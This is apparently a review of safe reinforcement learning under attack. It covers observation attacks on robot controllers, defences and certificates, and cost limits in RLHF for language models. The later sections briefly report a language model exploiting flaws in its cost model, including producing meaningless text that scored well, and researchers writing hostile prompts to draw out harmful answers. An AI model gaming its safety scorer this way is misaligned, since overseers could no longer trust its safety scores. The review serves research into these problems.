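*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the attacker's need for a copy of the policy and its critics. The attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and its own simulator for the task. It trains its own agent and a network that learns to distinguish the recorded states from those the agent visits. The network gives high scores to states unlike the recorded ones, and the attacker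 uses these scores in place of the unknown cost. Another network learns from the recordings to predict the next observation. At each step, the attacker finds the false observation that would lead its own agent to the highest-scoring next state, and shows that observation to the target policy.

The attack worked on policies that Liu and colleagues had released. At the largest perturbation sizes, it raised the Car's cost from 1.1 to 125 in the Circle task and from 0.1 to 257 in the Run task, in 300-step episodes. It raised the cost more than random noise did in 12 of 15 combinations of task and perturbation size, and more than both of Liu and colleagues' attacks in 7 of those 12. It was much weaker in Run tasks when the perturbations were small. At a size of 0.05, it raised the Car's cost only to 1.9, less than random noise did.

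Keeping recordings of the target policy secret may not help much, because attacks using recordings of a different safe policy for the same task worked about as well. Adding noise or random behaviour to released recordings had inconsistent effects, and in the Drone's Run task it sometimes made the attack many times more damaging.

Fan and colleagues also measured how often episodes ended early. In the Drone-Circle task, raising the perturbation size from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the cost per step from 0.09 to 0.26 and the share of episodes that ended early from 4 to 94 percent. A drone that fails quickly has less time to incur cost, which could explain why Drone-Circle had both the lowest reward and the lowest cost under Liu and colleagues' reward-seeking attack.

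The most persuasive test used a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. Its policy was allowed to speed on less than 5 percent of steps and, without an attack, sped on 4.2 percent. The attack drove the robot off the track in 17 of 19 runs, while the robot stayed on in all 20 runs without an attack and all 5 with random noise of the same size. The attacker changed the robot's internal encoding of the camera image and its measured speed and turning rate, not what the camera saw, so the test represents a break-in to the robot's software. A cost-seeking attack that used the robot's own critic caused only 3 exits in 10 runs. Fan and colleagues found that the critic's predictions barely changed within the permitted range and that the attack mainly reduced the throttle, which supports the view that inaccurate critics weaken such attacks.

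### Defences against newer attacks

Fan and colleagues then attacked defended policies that Liu and colleagues had released. These are the average costs at a perturbation size of 0.10:

| Training | Car-Circle | Drone-Circle | Drone-Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Under random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Under the cost-seeking attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Under the reward-seeking attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
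| KL penalty with the cost-seeking attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |

Adversarial training gave little protection in Circle tasks and made matters worse in Drone-Run. But the attacks in these tests had a perturbation size of 0.10, which is twice the size Liu and colleagues report using in training for the Car and four times the size for the Drone. The results show that the protection does not extend far beyond the attacks used in training, but they do not show that it fails against attacks of the size used there.

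The KL penalty's success is harder to interpret. With the penalty, unattacked reward in Drone-Run fell from 1,137 to 553. In Liu and colleagues' own test in Car-Circle, policies trained with the same penalty had a cost of 91 under a smaller attack. Fan and colleagues tested only one policy per setting, which may have been unusually robust, or their attack may miss weaknesses that an attack using the policy's critics would find.

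They report a similar result for FOCOPS policies that drove more slowly in Car-Run. These policies earned rewards of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the ordinary policy. Attacks of sizes up to 0.10 caused no cost, and at 0.20 the cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the ordinary policy. This fits the idea that slower driving leaves room for error. But FOCOPS policies with a similar reward per step had costs of 25 to 27 under Liu and colleagues' attacks at a size of 0.05.

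An attacker can also plan its perturbations across time. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) limits how much the perturbation may change from one step to the next, and lets that limit grow as the attack continues. The attack tries to raise cost and lower reward together. On two tasks with a ball-shaped robot, it did far more damage to adversarially trained policies than the cost-seeking attack, raising cost from 8.6 to 25.3 in Circle and from 4.6 to 29.3 in Run. With the Car robot, the two attacks had nearly the same effect.

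Their defence trains a network to estimate the highest cost that any permitted perturbation could cause, and applies the cost limit to that estimate. Two further constraints make the sequence of rewards less predictable to the attacker. Under the linked attack, the resulting policies had costs between 0.2 and 3.8 on the four tasks, lower than those of any competing method. The headline 190-fold reduction is for Car-Run, relative to policies trained on random noise. On the same task, the reduction relative to Liu and colleagues' adversarial training was only from 0.36 to 0.18.

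In tests that removed one part at a time, the limit on the estimated worst cost provided most of the safety, while the constraints on reward mainly helped the agent earn more reward. Liu and colleagues' training still had the lowest cost on all four tasks under the cost-seeking attack, which it was designed to resist. Xu and colleagues have therefore improved on it for linked attacks but not for the cost-seeking attack.

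### Certificates

Tests like these can only show that known attacks fail, whereas a certificate proves that no attack up to a given size can succeed. Several recent certificates for reinforcement learning cover only reward. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) trains policies to have a high guaranteed return under attack, for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) derives a guarantee for agents that avoid risky returns. It finds that risk-averse training generally raises the guaranteed value, though more risk aversion does not always raise it further.

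A guarantee that the reward stays above some level would not make a cost-limited agent safe. In Car-Run, a guarantee of at least 500 would have held under both of Liu and colleagues' attacks, even though the car broke its speed cap on most steps.

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, certify safety itself. Their agent has one network that estimates the state from a high-dimensional observation, such as a camera image, and another that picks an action for that state. For a given perturbation size, the method works as follows:

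1. It bounds how far an attack could shift the estimated state.
2. It finds every action the agent might choose within those bounds.
3. It simulates each of those actions from the true state and repeats the process from every resulting state.

If no branch reaches an unsafe state within a set number of steps, the policy is safe against all attacks of that size from that starting point. The method then repeats the check with a larger attack size, and the certificate is the largest size that passes.

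This requires a simulator that gives the exact outcome of each action, and the number of branches can grow quickly. If an attacker could force either of two actions at each of 20 steps, there would be about a million branches. The certificate also applies to a hard constraint and does not bound an average cost, so it can't directly confirm that an agent would stay below an average cost limit of 25 under attack.

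Other defences correct the agent's actions while it runs. *Fault Tolerant Neural Control Barrier Functions for Robotic Systems under Sensor Faults* (2024) trains a neural network as the barrier that keeps a robot in its safe region, and penalises the network for classing unsafe states as safe. *GUARDIAN* (2026) computes every real state that could have produced a corrupted measurement, then looks for the action that is safest across all of them. If a car's speedometer could be wrong by 0.05, such a filter would have to allow for a speed 0.05 above the reading. The designer must know the strength of the attack in advance, because an attack stronger than expected could put the real state outside the set the filter considers.

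## Whether a margin withstands an adversary

Adversarial training needs an attacker in the training loop, and a filter that corrects actions needs a model of the system. A margin incentive needs neither, because it only changes the training objective. It would be a cheap defence if a policy well inside its cost limit could absorb the cost that an attack adds. The argument for this has five premises:

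1. Training without a margin incentive leaves the policy at the limit, with no margin.
2. Without a margin, any attack that raises cost breaks the limit.
3. A margin incentive leaves a margin.
4. That margin is larger than the cost an attacker can add.
5. The margin loses less reward than other defences do.

The argument depends mainly on premise 4, because it is the only one that compares the margin with the attacker's power. If a policy has a margin of 5 and an attack adds 180, the policy exceeds its limit even if all the other premises are true.

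### The premises about margins and their price

Premise 1 holds for the best permitted policy when the limit binds, but trained policies often differ from that policy. Liu and colleagues trained Car-Run policies with an ordinary PID multiplier, and these policies left 97 percent of their limit unused with no incentive to do so.

Premise 2 follows from definitions. Liu and colleagues call an attack effective if it raises expected cost, so any effective attack pushes a policy that is already at the cost limit over it.

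Premise 3 is plausible, but whether it holds depends on the settings. IP3O's curve produces a margin only if the penalty factor exceeds the shadow price. Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization finished 3 to 6 percent below its limits. Asking for a larger margin doesn't guarantee one. *OmniPiano* (2026), a benchmark in which simulated robot hands play the piano, trained two constrained algorithms with limits of 4.32, 14.4, 43.2 and 144 on the power the hands' actuators use. After 5 million steps, both had average costs above the strictest limit.

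The same experiment bears on premise 5. Constrained Policy Optimization earned less reward and pressed the keys less accurately under the two stricter limits than under the two looser ones. The other algorithm, CUP, showed no such pattern and was least accurate under the loosest limit. Each setting had only three runs, so the exception may be noise. On the Ant velocity task, the comparison between algorithms suggested that a margin of 5 reduces the return by about 2 percent, whereas adversarial training reduced the reward of Liu and colleagues' robots by 10 to 56 percent. Comparing these reductions is fair only if the margin gives protection similar to that of adversarial training.

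A safety margin may not withstand an adversary, because it can never exceed the cost limit when costs cannot be negative. With a limit of 25 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, an attack that causes 26 unsafe steps breaks the limit even if the policy has zero cost without the attack. An attack that keeps a robot above its speed cap for a whole episode can add 1,000 to the cost.

### An upper bound on the damage

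Liu and colleagues prove an upper bound on the cost that an observation attack can add over an episode. It uses three quantities besides the discount factor γ:

- Lε, the policy's sensitivity L times the perturbation size ε. It limits how much probability the attack can move from some actions to others in any state.
- C_m, the highest possible cost of one step.
- p, the highest probability, over all states and actions, of entering an unsafe state on the next step.

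The bound is

added cost ≤ 2LεC_m × [1/(1 − γ) + 4γLε/(1 − γ)²] × [p + γ/(1 − γ)].

They state the result as the limit plus this amount, but in the proof they measure the increase from the policy's own cost. A policy is therefore guaranteed to stay within its limit if its margin is at least this amount.

With γ = 0.99, C_m = 1, p = 1 and Lε = 0.001, this gives

2 × 0.001 × (100 + 39.6) × (1 + 99) ≈ 28,

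which is more than a limit of 25. With Lε = 0.0001, it gives

2 × 0.0001 × (100 + 3.96) × (1 + 99) ≈ 2.1.

The bound uses discounted costs, and a limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000 is a discounted cost of only about 2.5. Even at Lε = 0.0001, a guarantee would therefore require a margin of more than 80 percent of the limit, which makes the second result less practical than it looks.

These attacks are also very weak. If a policy draws its action from a bell curve, an attacker at Lε = 0.001 can move the average action by only 0.25 percent of the standard deviation. At Lε = 0.0025 the bound reaches about 100, the highest discounted cost possible, so it guarantees nothing against stronger attacks. It also gives no useful guarantee for a policy that always takes its preferred action, because any change in that action moves all of the probability.

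The real damage may be far smaller than this loose upper bound, so the bound does not prove that a margin fails. Some of the looseness comes from two unnecessary factors of 2 in the proof. Removing them lowers the result for Lε = 0.001 from 28 to 12 without any new assumption.

### Smoothness, distance and recovery

The formula shows that a policy can be protected by more than unused cost, most clearly by smoothness. If the policy's actions barely change when its observations change, L is small and the attacker has little influence. A policy that ignored its observations would be immune to observation attacks but useless for most tasks.

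Liu and colleagues also conclude from the term p that a safe policy should keep its distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but p hardly affects the bound. For Lε = 0.001, lowering p from 1 to 0 reduces the bound only from 27.9 to 27.6. The other term in the last bracket, γ/(1 − γ) = 99, is much larger. It comes from assuming that one bad action can lead to a state from which every later step is unsafe.

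Most robots can do better than that, because they can steer out of a hazard or slow down. Let V be the highest expected cost that the policy would incur from any state if the attack stopped. The same proof works with γV in place of 99. If V = 5 and p = 0.05, the last bracket falls from 100 to 5 and the added cost falls from 28 to 1.4. So the ability to recover from a bad state can matter much more than a few units of unused cost.

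A margin incentive lowers the expected cost of the episodes the agent experiences, but it doesn't directly train the agent to escape from hazards, because an agent that stays far from them gets little practice at escaping. Adversarial training provides that practice because the attacker keeps pushing the agent into dangerous states.

### How much distance unused cost buys

A margin in expected cost usually brings some physical distance with it, and a second toy problem shows how much. Suppose a robot's speed varies from step to step in a bell curve with standard deviation s, and each of 1,000 steps above a speed cap costs 1. To have an expected cost of 25, the robot must keep its average speed 1.96s below the cap. An attack then raises its average speed by s or by half of s:

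| Unattacked cost | Average speed | Cost if attack adds 0.5s | Cost if attack adds s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.96s below cap | 72 | 169 |
| 20 | 2.05s below cap | 60 | 146 |
| 10 | 2.33s below cap | 34 | 92 |
| 1.5 | 2.97s below cap | 7 | 25 |

A margin of 5 barely helps because it moves the robot only 0.09s further from the cap. A smoother policy might halve the effect of the attack, which would reduce the attacked cost more than a margin of 15 does. If the policy is no smoother, the robot needs an unattacked cost of 1.5, a margin of 94 percent, to withstand the stronger attack.

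That large margin may still reduce reward only slightly. The robot only has to drive slower by about s, so if s is 5 percent of its speed, it covers about 5 percent less distance. The designer could get the same effect more directly by lowering the speed cap in training.

The margins that Yang and colleagues measured for Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization are much smaller. On HalfCheetah, the average cost was 432 under a limit of 450. If the robot's speed follows a bell curve, raising its average by 0.05 standard deviations would add the 18 steps needed to reach the limit. If that standard deviation is 10 percent of the average speed, the robot would have to run only half a percent faster. The attacks on Car-Run made the car roughly 11 percent faster. HalfCheetah may be harder to speed up than the car, but the margin would hold only if it were more than 20 times harder.

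### Policies with the same margin under attack

Liu and colleagues' Car-Run results come close to a controlled test of premise 4. They trained the car in seven ways, and every version had an unattacked cost of 0.16 or less. The margins were therefore nearly identical, at 4.8 to 5 out of 5. Reward in this task also indicates speed:

| Training | Unattacked reward | Reward under cost-seeking attack | Cost under attack |
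|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 561 | 625 | 184 |
| Under random noise | 557 | 584 | 184 |
| KL penalty, action-change attack | 534 | 567 | 14 |
| KL penalty, cost-seeking attack | 552 | 568 | 3 |
| KL penalty, reward-seeking attack | 549 | 568 | 26 |
| Adversarial, cost-seeking attack | 506 | 553 | 0 |
| Adversarial, reward-seeking attack | 498 | 549 | 0 |

With almost the same margin, the attacked cost ranged from 0 to 184. Unused cost therefore can't explain which policies were safe.

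Judging by the rewards, the adversarially trained cars' protection seems to have come mostly from their distance to the speed cap. The attack raised their rewards by 47 and 52, not much less than the 64 it added for the ordinary car. But without an attack they drove about 10 percent slower than the ordinary car, and even under attack they did not reach its unattacked speed. The protection of the car trained with a KL penalty on the cost-seeking attack seems to have come mostly from smoothness. This car drove almost as fast as the ordinary car, with less than 2 percent lower unattacked reward, and the attack added only 16 to its reward.

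Average speed isn't the whole explanation. Under the same attack, FOCOPS policies had an average reward of only 540 but a cost of 27. They may have crossed the side boundaries or varied their speed more, since a low average speed does not guarantee that the car stays below the cap on every step.

The slower FOCOPS policies that Fan and colleagues tested withstood perturbations up to a size of 0.10, even when the attacker could use the policy's own gradients. This is evidence that a margin of speed protects against attacks up to that size. It isn't evidence specifically for a margin of expected cost, because the ordinary policy's cost was also close to zero when it wasn't attacked.

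In one case, the policy with the larger margin did worse under attack. Xu and colleagues trained a ball-shaped robot on a Run task. After ordinary training, its cost was 4.6 without an attack and 10.6 under the cost-seeking attack. After training under random noise, its cost was zero without an attack and 141 under the same attack.

### Random disturbances and chosen ones

A margin may be more useful against ordinary sensor noise than against an adversary. In Xu and colleagues' two Run tasks, policies trained under random noise had a cost of zero when their observations were undisturbed and at most 0.2 when random noise was added. Under the cost-seeking attack, their costs were 59 and 141.

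But noise can also overwhelm a nearly complete margin. Fan and colleagues disturbed four policies that Liu and colleagues had released, and which they had presumably trained to their usual limit of 5. Each figure is an average over 20 episodes at a perturbation size of 0.10, and the attack used the policy's own gradients:

| Task | Undisturbed cost | Random noise | Chosen attack |
|---|---|---|---|
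| Car-Circle | 0.7 | 39 | 101 |
| Car-Run | 0.1 | 34 | 70 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.0 | 12 | 69 |
| Drone-Run | 0.0 | 129 | 267 |

Random noise alone pushed the agent over the limit on every task, by a factor of 2 to 26. These perturbations were larger than those Liu and colleagues used, so a margin might still withstand noise of a more ordinary size.

The physical robot in Fan and colleagues' study resisted noise much better, although its margin was small. With perturbations twice as large as in the main test, random noise did not drive it off the track in any of nine runs, so a test with random noise alone would have made it appear safe. An attack of the same size, again using the policy's gradients, drove it off in all nine, after a median of 35 steps.

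The published tests of margin incentives are even more limited. Hazra and colleagues motivate IP3O by uncertainty in the environment, but they report no attack experiment. Yang and colleagues list resistance to adversarial attacks among the reasons to study safe learning, but the main text of their paper reports tests only on unseen random seeds. None of the attack studies discussed here includes either algorithm, so premise 4 lacks a direct test for either.

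### Changed dynamics and actions

An adversary can also disturb the agent's actions or the environment itself, and a smooth policy helps less against these attacks. An observation attack works through the policy, so a policy that reacts weakly to false readings limits the damage. A gust of wind or a weakened brake acts after the policy has chosen its action. The agent then needs a large enough margin to absorb the disturbance, and it must react strongly enough to correct for it. A policy made very smooth to resist false readings may correct for real disturbances too slowly.

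In the earlier braking example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needed 25 metres to stop. If oil on the road reduces its braking from 8 to 5 metres per second squared, it needs 40. A car 30 metres from a wall has 5 metres to spare on a dry road but is 10 metres short on an oily one. The unused part of an average cost limit does not reflect this difference if the car has trained only on dry roads.

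*Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (2023) counts a state as safe only if the agent can stay safe from it forever under any disturbance within given bounds. For the car, this would exclude any position from which it could not stop on oil. The safe states form a robust invariant set, which the method learns together with the policy. In classic control tasks, the policy never violated the constraints under a learned worst-case disturbance, while the other algorithms violated them substantially. This is encouraging evidence for a margin measured in states, but the problems were small, and the learned disturbance may not have been the worst possible.

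*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (2023) treats the problem as a two-player game in which the agent controls the actions and an adversary controls the disturbances. Sensor noise, model errors and physical disturbances all count as the adversary's moves. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) instead specifies a set of possible dynamics and requires the policy to meet its constraints under all of them. The method does not rely on strong duality, the property that justifies searching for a single correct Lagrange multiplier in the ordinary problem.

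*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (2026) argues that a single adversary may not be enough, because the disturbance that lowers reward the most can differ from the one that raises cost the most. For a delivery robot, a blocked road might ruin the reward without causing any danger, while a slight push near a kerb might be dangerous but barely affect the reward. An adversary that attacks a weighted sum of reward and cost can miss both of these disturbances. The paper's algorithm learns a model of the environment and requires the constraint to hold against the adversary that raises cost the most.

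The evidence on other kinds of margin is thinner. *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) limits the highest cost at any time instead of the total cost. It trained a HalfCheetah robot with disturbed dynamics of strength 2.0 and tested it at 1.5. In the test, the robot stayed under the threshold and earned more reward than the comparison methods, although it had earned less during training. This shows that the protection extends to disturbances milder than those in training, but not whether it extends to harsher ones or to an adaptive adversary.

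*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) constrains the average of the worst returns and tests its policies with disturbed observations and dynamics. These policies were more robust than policies from common algorithms on several simulated robots. But the constraint applies to reward, not to a separate safety cost, so a policy could pass this test by driving too fast.

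These experiments all change the training disturbances, the definition of safety, or both, so they don't isolate the effect of unused expected cost. Their successes don't show what would happen if a designer added only a CELU curve or a tightened limit.

### An experiment that would decide

The direct test would compare several training methods at the same unattacked cost:

- P3O, with its boundary-only penalty
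- a PID multiplier with a tightened limit
- IP3O
- Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization
- adversarial training.

The real limit could be 25 for every method. The researchers would adjust each method's training limit until its policies had an unattacked cost of 20 in fresh test episodes, then repeat this for costs of 10 and 2. They would also train another set of P3O policies to the full limit to see what happens without a margin. Adversarially trained policies may need a looser training limit to reach the same unattacked cost, because their usual limit applies to the cost under attack.

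Costs of exactly zero would be a poor basis for comparison because, as Car-Run shows, zero-cost policies can differ greatly in their distance from danger. The experiment should also record the distance to the nearest hazard or speed cap, and how much the policy's actions change when its observations change. A sixth group, trained with an ordinary multiplier but with a lower speed cap or larger hazards, would test whether physical distance alone is a simpler defence.

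Each policy needs to be tested against an attacker adapted to it, since a policy trained against one attack can be weak against another. Adapting the attack is especially important for policies with a large margin, because their cost critics have few examples of danger to learn from. An attack that relies on such a critic may fail only because the critic is poorly trained, which would make the policy look safer than it is.

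Liu and colleagues' theory suggests a stronger attacker. They show that choosing the most harmful false observations is itself a Markov decision process, in which the attacker's action is the false observation and its reward is the agent's cost. An optimal attacker therefore exists and can be deterministic. The researchers could train an attacker against each finished policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, using the real cost incurred while the attack continues. Because this training can fail, they should also run the existing gradient attacks and keep whichever attack does the most damage.

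Random noise of the same size as the attack would serve as a control, and separate tests with disturbed actions and dynamics would show whether the margin also protects against those disturbances. The results should also include cost per step and how often episodes end early. Ten training runs per method would be a reasonable minimum. If costs under attack had a standard deviation of 20 across runs, ten runs per method would usually be enough to detect a difference of about 25 between two methods.

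The main comparison is between IP3O and the multiplier with a tightened limit. At the optimum, a penalty on total expected cost should produce the same policy as a stricter limit, so the two should have similar costs under attack. If IP3O did clearly better, its smoother training might have led to a policy that is less sensitive or stays further from hazards, and the recorded distances and action changes could show which. If the two had similar costs and both stayed under 25, premise 4 would hold for those tasks and attack sizes, and the tightened limit would be the simpler way to get that protection. Given the Car-Run results, it is more likely that both would far exceed the limit and only the policies trained for distance or smoothness would stay within it.

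## Cost limits and margins in training language models

Researchers also use cost limits to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. The policy is the language model. The state is the user's prompt plus the answer so far, and each action adds a token, a word or part of one. Reward measures how helpful the finished answer is, and cost measures how harmful it is.

Both scores come from neural networks trained on human judgments, because a simulator can't count harm the way it counts steps over a speed cap. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. A cost model learns from similar comparisons of harmfulness. Either model can be wrong, and an error in the cost model can give a harmful answer a low cost. Part of any margin therefore has to cover such errors.

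Learned costs can be negative, so a margin can be larger than the limit. For example, a language model with a limit of zero can have an average cost of −12, which is a margin of 12.

### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) combined RLHF with a cost limit. Labellers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or harmful. These marks give the cost a zero point. The cost model is trained so that σ(C), where σ is the logistic function, estimates the probability that an answer with cost C is harmful. A cost of 0 therefore means an estimated 50 percent chance that the answer is harmful, and a cost of −3 means a chance of about 5 percent.

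The original goal was for every answer to have a cost of zero or less. Because that is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, the training limited the average cost instead, using PPO and a learned multiplier. The multiplier shrank once the model met the limit, as it does for robots, so the incentive to stay within the limit faded.

Alpaca-7B went through three rounds of training, with a cost limit of 0 in the first and −3 in the other two. The tighter limit is 3 units inside the cost model's boundary between safe and harmful. Human labellers judged 53 percent of the original model's answers harmful, but only 2.45 percent of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model also gained 364 Elo points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means people would prefer its answers to the original's about 89 percent of the time for helpfulness and 80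 percent for harmlessness.

These are large gains on both measures, but it isn't clear how much the tightened limit contributed, because each round also used new prompts, newly labelled answers, and newly trained reward and cost models. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalties between 0.01 and 100, and none balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well as the learned multiplier.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, use the optimistic update to damp the multiplier's swings. They prove that the final policy converges to a neighbourhood of the best permitted policy. In their language-model experiment, the optimistic version scored better than ordinary training on both helpfulness and safety, but they report this only in charts. They chose large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable.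 The multiplier's step size was 0.5, compared with 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, so the experiment doesn't show how much the method would help at normal settings. The method still targets the limit itself, so it creates no margin.

### What an average can hide

Suppose a model gives 100 answers. Ninety have a cost of −5 and ten have a cost of +10. The average is −3.5, which meets a limit of −3 even though the ten high-cost answers are almost certainly harmful. If further training lowers the cost of the other ninety to −6, the average falls to −4.4 and the margin grows from 0.5 to 1.4, but the ten high-cost answers are unchanged.

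When a limit applies to average cost, safe answers can offset unsafe ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In one experiment, they started with a model whose average cost already met the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on average cost did not make it safer.

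Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization, penalises each answer separately by λ max(0, C), so a harmless answer can't offset a harmful one. The penalty is boundary-only, since answers with costs of −0.1 and −10 both incur nothing. The penalty factor λ can rise up to a cap but never fall. These are the results for Alpaca-7B, including SACPO, a method that trains directly on preference comparisons without reinforcement learning:

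| Training | Average cost | Safe answers, by cost model | Safe answers, by GPT-4 | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 44% | 24% | n/a |
| Safe RLHF | −12.5 | 91% | 51% | −0.7 |
| SACPO | −8.3 | 81% | 60% | −0.2 |
| Rectified Policy Optimization | −13.9 | 96% | 72% | +1.0 |

Safe RLHF had an average cost of -12.5, but the cost model rated 9 percent of its answers unsafe. The method with no margin incentive had an even lower average cost, so a large average margin is not evidence that a margin incentive produced it. On a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, the cost model rated 91 percent of answers safe with the per-answer penalty and 77 percent with Safe RLHF. Helpfulness rose by 0.2 with the per-answer penalty and fell by 1.2 with Safe RLHF.

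An ordinary language model cannot meet a strict limit on every answer, because it gives every possible answer some small probability. In practice, the per-answer penalty reduces the number of harmful answers without eliminating them.

### An allowance for sampling error

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical margin. During training, its method, HC-RLHF, adds K standard deviations to the average cost and compares the sum with the limit. It then tests the trained model on held-out prompts and releases it only if an upper confidence bound on the average cost is within the limit. Otherwise it returns no model.

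K is deliberately larger than the final test requires. With batches of 64 answers, 4,000 test prompts and 90 percent confidence, K is about 0.69. If costs have a standard deviation of 10, the training margin is about 7 units, while the final test needs only about 0.2. Including the standard deviation also makes it harder for harmless answers to offset harmful ones. In the example of 100 answers, the standard deviation is 4.5, so the margin would raise the average from −3.5 to −0.4, which exceeds a limit of −3 but meets a limit of zero.

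On 100 unseen prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's answer more helpful than Safe RLHF's in 55 cases and less helpful in 30, and less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29. In a single trial at each of five cost limits from 0 to −12, HC-RLHF met all five and Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. The comparisons did not include Safe RLHF with a limit tightened to match HC-RLHF's average cost, so a lower target alone might explain the gains.

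The method allows a 10 percent chance of returning a model that breaks the limit. None of 30 trials returned such a model, but the true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

However, the guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, not to harm itself. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the safe and harmful labels that Safe RLHF also used. A comparison depends only on the difference between two scores, so adding 5 to every score would fit the data equally well. A limit of zero therefore no longer marks the boundary between safe and harmful answers, and testing on more prompts can't fix that.

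### Limits on the worst answers

*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) limits the whole distribution of costs instead of its average. Its method, RAD, sorts the costs of the new model's answers and those of a reference model's answers from lowest to highest, then compares them rank by rank. The constraint requires a total improvement of at least 10. Some versions give more weight to the highest costs, which creates a tail margin relative to the reference model.

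The total includes only the ranks at which the new model improves. If all ranks had equal weight, large gains on harmless answers could therefore satisfy the constraint even if the worst answers got worse.

The reference model's average cost was about zero, so Safe RLHF was given a cost limit of −10 for comparison. The cost model classified 93 percent of Safe RLHF's answers as safe. The figure was 97 percent for the version of RAD that uses CVaR to weight only the tail, 92 percent for the version with equal weights, and 88 percent for the version that focused on a single quantile.

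The CVaR version had a higher average cost than Safe RLHF, and so a smaller average margin, but it gave fewer unsafe answers. This is good evidence that a tail margin can matter more than an average one. The CVaR version was somewhat less helpful, since the reward model tended to prefer Safe RLHF's answers. Three versions that weight the tail more gently reached 96 percent with about the same helpfulness as Safe RLHF.

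*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) instead limits how many safety examples a model may get worse on during fine-tuning for a new task. Each example pairs a prompt with a safe answer. In the main experiments, the model's loss on that answer may rise by more than 0.1 on at most 5 percent of examples. The penalty on an example starts as soon as its loss rises and grows linearly, which creates an incentive to keep a margin below the 0.1 threshold. An optional buffer adds an allowance for estimation error. But the method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, not reinforcement learning.

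When half of the training data was harmful, Qwen-3.5-4B fine-tuned with the defence gave harmful answers to 34 to 36 percent of harmful prompts, about the same as the 35 percent before fine-tuning. Without a defence, the share was 55 to 64 percent. The defended model lost less than 2 percentage points of accuracy on a sentiment task, but its accuracy on mathematics problems was only 27 percent, compared with 63 percent without the defence. The constraint only preserves the starting model's safety, so it can't make an unsafe model safe.

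None of the studies cited here compares a penalty that starts inside the limit with one that starts at the limit while keeping everything else, including the data and the cost model, the same. Peng and colleagues' comparison with Safe RLHF comes closest, and the penalty that starts at the limit did better. But that penalty also applied to each answer instead of the average, which probably mattered more than where it started.

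### Training against an imperfect cost score

Training searches for answers with high reward and low cost, and some of these will be harmful answers that the cost model has misjudged. A margin can cover errors smaller than itself, but a kind of harmful answer that the cost model scores at −10 would still easily meet a limit of −3. Tightening an average limit could even encourage such answers, since their low scores would help the model meet it.

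Cost models make errors fairly often. Safe RLHF's cost models matched human rankings of harmfulness 74 to 76 percent of the time. They correctly classified answers as safe or harmful 96 percent of the time in the first round and about 85 percent in the later two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) warns that a cost model may react to keywords instead of meaning, and proposes a new cost model along with a fixed penalty.

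Dai and colleagues collected fresh human labels and trained a new cost model in each round, which let people correct cost-model errors that the language model had exploited in the previous round. Their final figure of 2.45 percent is reassuring because it comes from human labellers rather than the cost model. Training also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, which limits its ability to find and exploit such errors.

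Peng and colleagues' results are less reassuring. They had to scale the reward and cost terms carefully, partly to stop the model from producing meaningless text that scored well. In the Alpaca-7B table, the cost model rated Safe RLHF safer than SACPO, but GPT-4 rated SACPO safer. This would be expected if Safe RLHF had learned to exploit flaws in its cost model. But GPT-4 judged a partly different set of prompts, and the order did not reverse on Llama3.2-3B. The different prompts may also partly explain why the cost model rated 96 percent of answers safe and GPT-4 only 72 percent.

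A better test would lower the cost score in steps and have people judge how harmful the answers are at each step. If harm stopped falling while the score kept falling, a larger margin would have no further benefit. None of these studies reports such a test.

### People who look for harmful answers

The other pressure comes from people who write prompts to obtain harmful output. A limit on average cost applies to the mix of prompts used in training, but these people choose their own prompts. In the example of 100 answers, someone who found and used only the ten prompts that led to harmful answers would get an average cost of +10, whatever the margin over all 100. Prompt writers also control the whole prompt, whereas an attacker on a robot's sensors could make only small changes to its observations.

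Dai and colleagues had researchers attack the model with hostile prompts before the second and third rounds. They added the successful prompts to the training data and kept a tenth of the prompts from each phase for evaluation. The final model was therefore tested on some hostile prompts, but people had written them against earlier versions.

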